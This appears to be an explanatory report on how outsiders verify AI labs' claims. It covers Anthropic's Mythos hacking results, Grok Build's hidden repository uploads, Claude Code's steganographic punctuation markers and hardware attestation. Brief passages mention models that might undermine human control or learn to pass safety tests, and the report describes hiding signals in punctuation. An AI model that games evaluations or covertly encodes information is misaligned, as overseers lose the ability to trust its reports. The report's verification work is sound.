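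Suppose that five labs run the same safety test and score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and that customers pay more for a model the higher they think it scored. If no lab publishes, customers assume each one scored the average, which is 50. The labs with 70 and 90 scored above that, so they publish. Customers can now work out that the silent labs average 30, so the lab with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the lab with 30 also publishes. Only the lab with 10 is still silent, and everyone can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, governments would hardly need to require disclosure.

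The theory assumes that a seller can stay silent but can't lie. If customers have no way to check, the lab that scored 10 can announce a 90. Sensible customers will then ignore every announcement, including the honest one, and go back to treating every lab as a 50. Chaudhury's results suggest that AI customers are often in this position. Regulators may not be able to help them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading statements about training data. It recommends that governments not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them.

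The simple version of the theory leaves out the harm that publishing can do to a lab. Suppose that harm equals a loss of 25 points for each lab. The labs with 90 and 70 still publish. The lab with 50 would gain only 20 points by publishing, because the silent labs average 30, so it stays silent and customers think it is worse than it is. A real lab that publishes might reveal a training method that rivals copy, or a list of books that helps authors sue for copyright infringement. These risks may be part of why labs keep their training data secret.

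A lab may also have an innocent reason for silence, such as never having run the test or having promised a partner to keep the result confidential. If customers know that four more labs never ran the test and would have averaged 50, but not which four, the labs that scored 10 and 30 can hide among them. The six silent labs would then average 40, so customers who assume that average overestimate both. Customers also have to notice the omission, and few will spot one missing test in a 28,000-word document.

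Readers can infer more from missing results when a lab has only weak excuses for withholding them. Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological and cyber attacks, but it did not share the results. A summary score would have taken little effort to publish and been of little use to an attacker. Readers therefore had some reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that the results were unflattering or the tests were poor.

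### Claims about models that outsiders cannot try

Readers can check the least when a lab describes a remarkable model but refuses to release it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published a small version and withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some machine-learning researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't test its claims.

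OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two researchers from Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then anyone could confirm that GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing prose, as OpenAI had said. The critics were closer to the truth about the danger, since no great wave of abuse followed the release. OpenAI might still have been sincere in February, when it had less evidence.

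In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model on the basis of much more specific claims. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment the model turned Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix important software before similar models became widely available.

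Anthropic also said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. More than 99% of its finds were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly describe them. For some of them, it published a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Anthropic promised to publish the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and see whether it matches. A match shows that Anthropic already had that exact document when it published the hash. Until Anthropic publishes the document, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

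According to Mashable, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had left out the rate of false alarms, a comparison with existing security tools and the amount of human review involved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that people should, for now, almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own models. Others accepted the company's reasoning, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

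A sample of 198 reports would have given a fairly precise estimate if Anthropic had chosen them at random, but it sent its contractors the flaws that looked most severe first. The contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the reports. Readers cannot tell from this figure how many of the model's other finds were real, so Khlaaf's complaint about false alarms was fair at the time.

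The British government's AI Security Institute soon provided better evidence on the model's abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that the institute ran itself. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

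In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). These results make it hard to believe Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. Anthropic also seems to have been right to expect rivals soon, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also substantially exceeded the institute's forecast of how fast such abilities would grow.

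The claim about thousands of severe flaws has been harder to settle. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard and a ledger of hashes for flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On November 2, 2026, the figures were as follows.

| Stage | Flaws | Whose judgement the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Anthropic's models |
| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 6,376 | Security firms that Anthropic engaged |
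| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic, which sent 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, by Anthropic's count |

A week later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, called the results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 finds, and the trade press repeated the number, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, found that VulnCheck's number differed from Anthropic's 629 because the two defined fixes differently. VulnCheck had counted entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix.

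The choice of denominator matters even more. VulnCheck's figures imply that maintainers have fixed about 0.6% of the flaws, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. They had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which is still low, though patches take time.

VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. It took this as a sign that the danger was overblown. But Anthropic looked for these flaws so that people could fix them before attackers found them, and if that worked, there would also be few attacks.

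VulnCheck had better evidence about the quality of the findings. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, which covers only the 17% of candidates that the outside firms reviewed. The rate also counts real bugs that someone else had already reported and ones that the maintainers don't think worth fixing. The share confirmed was lower at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received five findings from Mythos in the spring. VulnCheck recounts that three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. From a later batch of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still waiting for assessment.

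Severity ratings show a similar gap. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's models rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. In April, the contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings almost nine times in ten. The two comparisons may cover different flaws, and maintainers may play down problems in their own code. Still, a reader who relied on the April figure would probably have overestimated how many flaws were severe.

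Anthropic had admitted part of the problem before VulnCheck's article, saying in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had too few people to validate what its models found. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest of its own. But it could make its case, and KIberblick could correct VulnCheck, because Anthropic had published the ledger. The April 7 announcement alone would have given them too little information.

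### Publishing evidence before verifying claims

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the talk about verifying labs' safety claims is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and labs' good scores on existing tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers the labs' claims about this risk too vague for an auditor or anyone else to prove or disprove.

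Cotra therefore wants labs and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR wasn't lying about what it saw, but they could draw their own conclusions from the evidence. Labs could learn about each other's precautions in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially hard to arrange in private. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI development than lab employees do, could help set the standards. And if a lab hired a friendly evaluator, anyone could see how thin the investigation was.

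There are good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. If Anthropic had published its unpatched flaws in April, criminals could have used them the same day. Detailed results on biological weapons might teach someone how to make one. A lab's records may contain customers' private messages or methods that competitors would copy. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, since future models may learn the answers in training.

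Cotra accepts some of this. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods at length but left out the investigators' prompts and code, and Cotra expects evaluators will have to remove some trade secrets. The disagreement is mostly about how much to withhold and who decides. If a lab is allowed to withhold anything sensitive, it can also withhold embarrassing information, and readers will struggle to tell which it has done.

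The argument for publishing first is strongest for the vague claims Cotra has in mind. A promise to delete files within 30 days is already precise enough to audit, and publishing the server logs might expose the customers the promise protects.

Justified secrecy doesn't always have to be permanent. Most of the reason for hiding a software flaw disappears once users have installed the patch, so a lab can publish a hash of the details at the start and the details themselves later. Instructions for making a pathogen don't become safe to publish over time, so the public has to rely on someone with permission to see that kind of evidence.

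## Watching what the software does on the user's machine

A customer who runs a lab's program on her own computer can check what the lab has published about it by recording what the program sends over the network and by reading the program itself. In the summer of 2026, outsiders used these methods on coding agents from xAI and Anthropic and found behaviour that few customers knew about.

### Recording the traffic

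Coding agents encrypt what they send, so someone watching the network can see which server an agent contacts and roughly how much data it sends, but not the contents. The owner of the machine can read the contents with an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. This method uses certificates, the digital credentials that servers use to prove their identity to programs that contact them.

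1. The tester installs a proxy, such as the free program mitmproxy. The proxy creates its own authority for issuing certificates, and she sets her computer to trust it.
2. She starts the agent with a setting that routes its traffic through the proxy. When the agent tries to contact the lab's server, the proxy answers in the server's place, with a certificate it has just issued in that server's name.
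3. The agent accepts the certificate and encrypts its request in a way that the proxy can undo. The proxy saves a readable copy, encrypts the request again and forwards it to the real server.
4. The tester searches the saved copies for anything that should not have left the machine.

This simple version of the method doesn't work on programs that use certificate pinning, a defence in which a program accepts only certificates that its developer chose in advance.

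To trace data back to a particular file, testers plant a canary in it, which is a string that appears nowhere else. If only one file contains CANARY7F3A9 and that string turns up in a request, the agent must have sent text from that file. Not finding the string is weaker evidence, because programs often compress files before sending them and a search for the original text will miss it unless the tester first unpacks the data she captured.

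### Reading the program

Anyone who installs an agent receives a copy of it, though rarely in the form its developers wrote. Grok Build, xAI's agent, came as a compiled program, which consists of processor instructions that people find hard to follow. However, server addresses, file names and error messages usually remain as readable text, and a standard tool can list them. Claude Code contains JavaScript that Anthropic has minified, using a tool that removes spacing and replaces meaningful names with short ones. A patient reader can still work out the logic.

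Reading the program can uncover code that runs only in unusual circumstances, which a traffic recording would miss unless the tester happened to create those circumstances. But programs also contain code that never runs, so a recording is better evidence that something happened.

### What Grok Build sent

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, applied both methods to Grok Build. cereblab is the pseudonym of an independent researcher, who tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac in July 2026 with an ordinary consumer login. The passwords in the test files were fake, so the experiment exposed no real ones.

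Grok Build sent data to xAI through two channels. One carried the conversation to the model, including the contents of any file the agent read, and the other carried data to storage. In one test, the agent read a .env file, where developers often keep passwords, and sent it to the model with the fake passwords intact. It also put the same text into a session archive for storage. cereblab accepts that a cloud agent must send the files it works on, but objects that Grok Build did not blank out the passwords and that xAI was storing a copy of the text as well as processing it.

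The more serious finding concerned files the agent had not read. Developers usually keep a project's files and their history in a repository. The program git records this history as a series of commits, or saved versions. cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a real repository and prompted the agent with "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files."

During this session, the client sent a request of 152,102 bytes to xAI's storage address, and the server accepted it. The request contained a git bundle, a single file that packs up a repository. cereblab cloned the captured bundle with git and got back 47 files and the full history of four commits. The files included the planted one, with its marker intact. The same test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

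The history matters because people sometimes save a password in a repository by mistake and delete it later. The password remains in the old commits, and it was also in the bundle.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the capture doesn't show that the model disobeyed an instruction, though many people who heard about the test concluded that it had. The upload went through a separate channel, so the model may have read nothing, as cereblab asked, while the client around it uploaded the whole folder. Instructions to the model therefore didn't protect the user, because the model didn't control the upload.

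Another test measured how large the uploads could get. cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random files that the agent never read. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB (about 5.5 billion bytes) before cereblab stopped the recording. The model channel carried only 192 KB, far too little to hold the files, so the model can't have read them. The uploads continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the server had begun refusing requests to the model.

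The storage channel had carried about 27,800 times as much data as the model channel, a ratio that news reports repeated widely. TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, for example, compared the upload with what the coding task "actually required". But the ratio depends mostly on how large a repository cereblab chose to make, and cereblab did not record the prompt for that session. The test with the planted file, in which the entire upload was only about 150 KB, is stronger evidence of what Grok Build did to an ordinary project. The larger upload mainly shows that Grok Build did not stop uploading a repository because of its size.

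Switching off "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads, because that setting controlled only training. cereblab had switched it off before the test with the planted file, but the server's reply to the client still listed uploads as enabled.

### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab published a list of what the tests had not established. They did not show that xAI trained a model on anyone's code, because network traffic can't reveal that. They did not cover every kind of account or combination of settings. cereblab had looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation script and the quick-start guide, so xAI might have mentioned them somewhere else. The researcher had tried four sizes of repository but kept the log for only the largest, and had stopped that recording before all 12 GB could arrive.

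cereblab also made no claim about files that developers tell git to ignore, a common way to keep passwords out of a repository. The Hacker News, a security news site, says that such files stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed them. This is how git bundles normally work. However, Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home directory, the folder that holds all of a person's files, and reported seeing it upload SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), a password database and family-album material such as photos and videos. Nobody has published a capture of that upload.

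One of cereblab's early conclusions, which would have cleared xAI, was wrong. A reading of network use showed less than a megabyte leaving the Grok process, so cereblab inferred that the large uploads had failed and that the program had deleted them from the disk. But the reading covered only one process. A separate process handled the uploads, and some went straight to storage that xAI rented from Google, without passing through xAI's own address. The proxy's record of the requests showed that they had succeeded, so cereblab retracted the inference.

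In a comment under cereblab's report, a developer called wetlink confirmed the main finding on a second Mac with an identical copy of the program. The client's log listed 339 snapshots queued for upload from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's whole home directory. The queued uploads may not have arrived, so the log supports the claim about home directories but doesn't prove it.

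Other coding agents did not behave this way in similar tests. The Hacker News reports that cereblab found no repository upload from Claude Code or Codex, and none from Google's Gemini in an idle session, though Gemini hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task. In October The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI models, tested newer versions of the same three tools, running each one three times with markers in four places. It found neither a marker nor a git bundle in any request. The largest request outside the model channel, about 400 KB from Codex, contained the names of performance measurements and no file contents. All nine runs used the same prompt, the same machine and the default settings.

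### What xAI said about the uploads

According to TNW, xAI marketed Grok Build with the claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". Basenor's *xAI Launches Grok Build* similarly reports that the company promised no code would reach its servers in normal operation. Both accounts are second-hand, and the software company Verdent found nothing about storage or uploads in xAI's launch announcement. If xAI did make the claim, it was false even without the repository uploads, since the model has to receive the code it works on.

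cereblab's report came out on July 12. On July 13 the researcher ran the same version six more times and saw no storage uploads at all. The server was now sending the client a setting called "disable_codebase_upload" with the value "true". A second developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same setting on another account. The program on the users' machines had not changed, so xAI must have stopped the uploads from its own end. The Hacker News cites a separate analysis that found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, which meant that xAI could have started the uploads again without anyone installing an update.

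The company, by then posting as SpaceXAI, also gave its first public answer on July 13. It said it never kept code from business customers with zero data retention, and that other users could type /privacy to turn off retention and delete data they had already sent. cereblab had tested only consumer accounts, so the captures neither support nor contradict the company's claim about business customers.

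cereblab did test the privacy command and found that it governs retention and does not block sending. This was consistent with xAI's description of the command. It also meant that the command did not deal with the original complaint, which was that the code had left users' machines in the first place.

Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote that keeping some data was "helpful for debugging issues" and that privacy settings were "always respected". On July 15 the company made a narrower claim: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Whether this is true depends on which setting it refers to. In wetlink's tests, a line in a configuration file did stop the repository upload, even when wetlink tried to force uploads on another way. So the claim may well be accurate for the few people who knew about that line. A user who had switched off "Improve the model" would probably think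 the claim applied to her too, but cereblab's capture shows that the client would have uploaded her repository anyway.

In the same announcement, xAI acknowledged that during the early beta it had retained data by default for everyone without zero data retention. cereblab had already shown that the server accepted the uploads and had found the name of a storage area, "grok-code-session-traces", inside the program, but outsiders could not look in that storage area to confirm that xAI kept the data. CyberInsider, another security site, noted that the company still had not said exactly what it had collected, how many users were affected, how long it kept the data or whether it would notify anyone.

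xAI has not explained why the client uploaded whole repositories either. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, a newsletter for software engineers, argued that debugging can't account for the git history or the password files, and called it malicious to collect them without telling developers. Gergely nevertheless guessed that a few engineers had probably just wanted to make debugging easier. The newsletter also complained that the client sent passwords "unencrypted", which goes beyond the evidence. cereblab found that the client had not removed the passwords, but it did encrypt them on the way to xAI, which is why cereblab needed a proxy to read them.

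Somebody at xAI wrote the upload code on purpose. The captures can't show whether the people behind the company's marketing and later statements knew about the code, so they don't settle whether the reported marketing claim was a lie.

Musk also promised on July 13 that all data users had uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". Two days later the company said it was deleting the retained data. TNW found that no independent audit had confirmed this, and Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* listed as open questions how customers could verify the deletion and whether anyone had looked at the data. Deletion would not undo any earlier access, so The Hacker News told users to replace every password and key that Grok Build could have sent, including ones in old commits, which protects them whether or not xAI keeps its promise.

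### The release of Grok Build's source code

Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had already made its coding agent's source code public, publicly needled Musk about the uploads. Within hours Musk promised to publish Grok Build's code, and xAI did so on July 15. Willison counted 844,530 lines and found remnants of the upload system. One function that used to send session data now always returned an error indicating that the upload was unavailable. xAI had published the code as a single commit, so readers could not see when its engineers had added the upload code or what they had written about it at the time.

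Reports disagree about whether xAI could easily resume the uploads. *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says that xAI could in theory do so without updating the client. That was a fair description of version 0.2.99, in which uploads depended on a setting from the server. It fits the published code less well, because the developers hard-coded an error into the upload function, and the server can't switch it off. xAI would have to send users a new version to restore the function.

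In October The Stochastic Parrot searched the published code for "disable_codebase_upload" and "git bundle" and found neither. Version 0.2.93 had obeyed a setting called "disable_codebase_upload", so the code that xAI published must differ from the program that customers were running in early July. Readers can use the published code to learn about the later product, but not to reconstruct what happened then.

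The published code may also differ from the current product. According to xAI's README, the company periodically copies the code from an internal repository. TechDevNotes, which tracks Grok Build releases, lists a later version that finishes "pending trace uploads" before it closes. The client can therefore still upload something, but a trace is a record of a session, so this doesn't mean that xAI has resumed collecting repositories. A user would have to run the capture again to find out what the client sends.

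The release was also hasty. Gergely reports that the engineer Elliot Arledge hit more than 190 errors when trying to run the project's own tests. After Arledge fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Outsiders could find and fix such errors within days because they had the code, but this did not affect the data that xAI already held.

### The markers in Claude Code

Two weeks before the Grok Build report, a developer found something much smaller and better hidden in a rival product, Claude Code. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) describes how the developer read the minified code of version 2.1.196 out of concern for privacy. The code contained a function that could hide a message in the punctuation of a sentence, a technique called steganography. Claude Code uses this sentence to tell the model the date at the start of a session, for example "Today's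 date is 2026-06-30."

The function ran only if the user had set a server address other than Anthropic's. Companies do this to route requests through their own gateway, and customers of unofficial resellers do it too. The function compared the address with two lists. One contained 147 internet domains, many belonging to Chinese companies or to services that resell access to Claude. The other contained 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek".

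| Custom server address | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Matches neither list | Ordinary |
| Matches a listed domain | First look-alike character |
| Contains a listed keyword | Second look-alike character |
| Matches both | Third look-alike character |

If the computer was also set to one of two Chinese time zones, the function replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. Four possible apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, so the sentence could carry three yes-or-no facts about the user. The code shows that the time zone had no effect without a custom address, although some reports implied that a Chinese time zone alone triggered the marking.

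Anthropic had also scrambled the two lists. The scrambling was easy to undo, but it kept the domain names from showing up in a simple search of the program's text. The same kind of search in xAI's client would reveal the name of the storage area.

*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) independently confirmed the finding. Schmalbach compared older versions and found that 2.1.90 wrote the date normally and 2.1.91 introduced the altered date. Schmalbach also ran a reconstruction of the function on sample addresses, and it produced the different apostrophes as expected. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, and so did not claim that the markers always reached Anthropic. A request to a custom address goes first to whoever runs that server, who might not pass the sentence on unchanged.

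After the story spread, an Anthropic engineer wrote on X that the markers were "an experiment we launched in March". *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the engineer said they were meant to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Malwarebytes suggested that a US government order of June 12 restricting foreigners' access to the models might have been the trigger, but that order can't have triggered an experiment that began in March.

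Anthropic said it would remove the code. The security company Penligent reported that the removal was due in a release on July 1, and Agentpedia reported that Anthropic had shipped a new version to remove it. A week after the discovery, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the experiment. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose domains were on the list, banned its staff from using Claude Code.

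There is a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did. Resellers offer access to Claude without permission, and Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic may try to detect and stop them. There is a reason to keep a check secret, since a reseller who knows about it can adapt to it. The markers revealed very little about anyone, and most users never triggered them. Thereallo wrote that the feature was not malicious, Schmalbach declined to call it spyware, and Penligent found no evidence that it gave Anthropic hidden control over users' machines.

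The critics objected mainly to the concealment. Thereallo argued that hiding a signal in punctuation "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe", and thought that Anthropic could have sent the same information in an openly labelled field and described it in the documentation. Schmalbach suggested that the company could at least have told users, without revealing the method, that prompts might include information about their connection. The check also covered many people who were doing nothing wrong. Its first entry, "cn", matched every address ending in China's national suffix, including that of a company's private gateway.

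That last complaint has some merit, even though nobody has shown that Anthropic made a false statement about the markers. Customers who give a coding agent access to their files rely on the lab to tell them about anything unexpected. The discovery is a reason to ask what else Anthropic has not mentioned, but it is weak evidence about whether the company keeps a specific promise, such as deleting business data after 30 days, because different people there carry out that work on different machines.

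### What these methods miss

The two cases needed different methods. A canary works when a program sends a file's text, as Grok Build did, but it would not have found Claude Code's markers, which recorded facts about the user's connection, not text from files. Someone who recorded Claude Code's traffic under ordinary settings would have found nothing odd in the date. Even with a custom address, they would have had to notice that one apostrophe had different bytes from the usual one.

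Failing to find an upload is also weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose an agent uploaded the repository in one session out of five, at random. Three test runs would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a tester would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the upload happened only for certain accounts or in certain countries, a tester outside those groups would never see it. The Stochastic Parrot's nine clean runs make it unlikely that Claude Code, Codex or Gemini routinely uploads repositories by default, but they don't show what the tools do under other settings.

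Even a thorough test goes out of date. Malwarebytes advises companies to record which version of an agent they have approved and to review updates before installing them. A close enough review would have caught the change between Claude Code 2.1.90 and 2.1.91. It would have missed the change in Grok Build, where the same version stopped uploading repositories within a day or so because xAI had changed a setting on its server. To keep a test current, customers have to repeat the capture on their own type of account. Most lack the skill and time, so they depend on volunteers like cereblab.

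Testers also make mistakes. wetlink reported that two of Grok Build's privacy settings did nothing, then found that other settings on the test machine had been overriding them, and posted a correction the same day. Because wetlink and cereblab published their methods, other people could repeat the tests and dispute the results.

Neither method shows what happens on the lab's servers. Cereblab's captures could not show whether an xAI employee opened the planted file, whether xAI trained a model on it, or whether xAI has since erased it.

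## Proving what runs on the lab's computers

A customer can't install a proxy in a lab's data centre. Outside researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log certain data, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the AI servers Apple built to address this problem. Such systems try to give customers evidence about a server they can't inspect in person. A complete system combines published source code, a reproducible build, a public log of software versions and a signed statement from the server's hardware.

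### From source code to a running machine

Suppose a lab promises that its server doesn't keep prompts after answering them. The lab publishes the server's source code, and a programmer confirms that nothing in it saves prompts. This doesn't prove that the lab is keeping its promise, because the server runs a file that a program called a compiler makes from source code, and the lab may have made that file from different code. The code that xAI published for Grok Build, for instance, differed from the program its customers had been running.

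Even an honest lab could ship a program that does something that isn't in its source code. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a rigged compiler that could cause this in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Whenever the compiler compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it added both of these behaviors to the new compiler. The culprit could then remove every trace from the source code. Programmers could read the source of both programs and find nothing wrong, but the secret password would still work.

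A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then compile the lab's published code and compare the file's hash with that of the program the lab runs. Without a reproducible build, a lab could publish harmless code and run a program that copies every prompt. Reproducibility alone doesn't defeat Thompson's trick, since everyone who used the same rigged compiler would get the same rigged file. Programmers can guard against that by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one, which an attacker is unlikely to have rigged in the same way.

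The lab could still run the checked program for most customers and a different one for a journalist. A public log makes this hard to hide. It lists the hash of every version the lab has released, and the lab can add entries but can't change or remove them unnoticed. The customer's client deals only with servers whose program is on the list. A lab can still list a harmful program, but doing so leaves a permanent record. Somebody therefore still has to examine the listed programs. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), a talk by the founder of a company that sells a similar service, distinguishes publishing a program from trusting it.

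The client also needs to know which program a particular server is running. It can learn this through attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware. As the server starts, a protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software, known as a measurement, and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. The chip's maker certifies the key. Without attestation, a lab could publish and log a clean program while its servers ran another one. The signed statement must also cover the encryption key the client will use. Otherwise, as Mortensen explains, the server could present reassuring evidence and then have the client encrypt its data for some other machine.

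The program usually runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The lab's administrators control the rest but aren't supposed to be able to read what is inside this area.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. Suppose a user asks her iPhone to summarise a long email thread.

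1. The phone puts together a request containing the text, the model it needs and some settings. It adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying her. Mortensen compares this to a coin in an amusement arcade, since the machine accepts the coin without knowing who bought it.
2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company operates, so Apple doesn't see the phone's network address.
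3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out work among the servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It has no information about who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the server's measurement in Apple's public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. If a server is running a program that is not in the log, it gets nothing it can read.
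6. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

If an Apple engineer secretly added a logging routine to a server, the server's measurement would change and phones would stop sending it requests. The approved software also has no remote login or general-purpose logging, so staff have few ways to look inside. Only the kinds of log entry that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine.

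If Apple itself wanted to add the logging routine, it would have to sign the new program and enter it in the log. Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Phones may therefore send data to a program for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple couldn't hide the routine by publishing a version without it, because that version's hash would not match the one in the log.

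Apple publishes the compiled programs, but source code for only some of the components that matter most to security, and it does not offer a fully reproducible build. Researchers mostly have to examine the compiled file. This is slower than reading source code, but a careful enough examiner could find Thompson's secret password, which would be in the compiled file. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the server software on an ordinary Mac, and the company pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

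All this still requires some trust in Apple, which designs the chips, issues the certificates, keeps the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. The security company Trail of Bits concluded in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users "only limited guarantees" because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A dishonest Apple could in principle certify a server with doctored hardware. As a partial safeguard, an outside observer monitors Apple's checks on new servers.

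In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that, for components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation will depend on at least two independent vendors. A forger would have to defeat both, which partly answers the complaint about Apple's keys. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the open-source software that Apple and Google wrote for the host machines. Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

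### What the other companies offer

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, and Meta uses a system called Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. Both resemble Apple's system but differ in who does the checking.

| System | Who checks the server's program | Who keeps the log | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Apple | Compiled programs and some source code |
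| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | Google | Hashes and an auditor's public report |
| Meta's Private Processing | The WhatsApp app on the user's phone | Cloudflare | Compiled programs, for eligible researchers |

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design of Private AI Compute. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the user's device encrypts its data with a public key built into its software. Google keeps the matching private key in an internal store, and only a server approved by another Google system can use it. The user therefore relies on Google to inspect Google's own servers. The reviewers thought that this protected users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose their data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes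 letting outside experts inspect the attestations as a plan for later releases.

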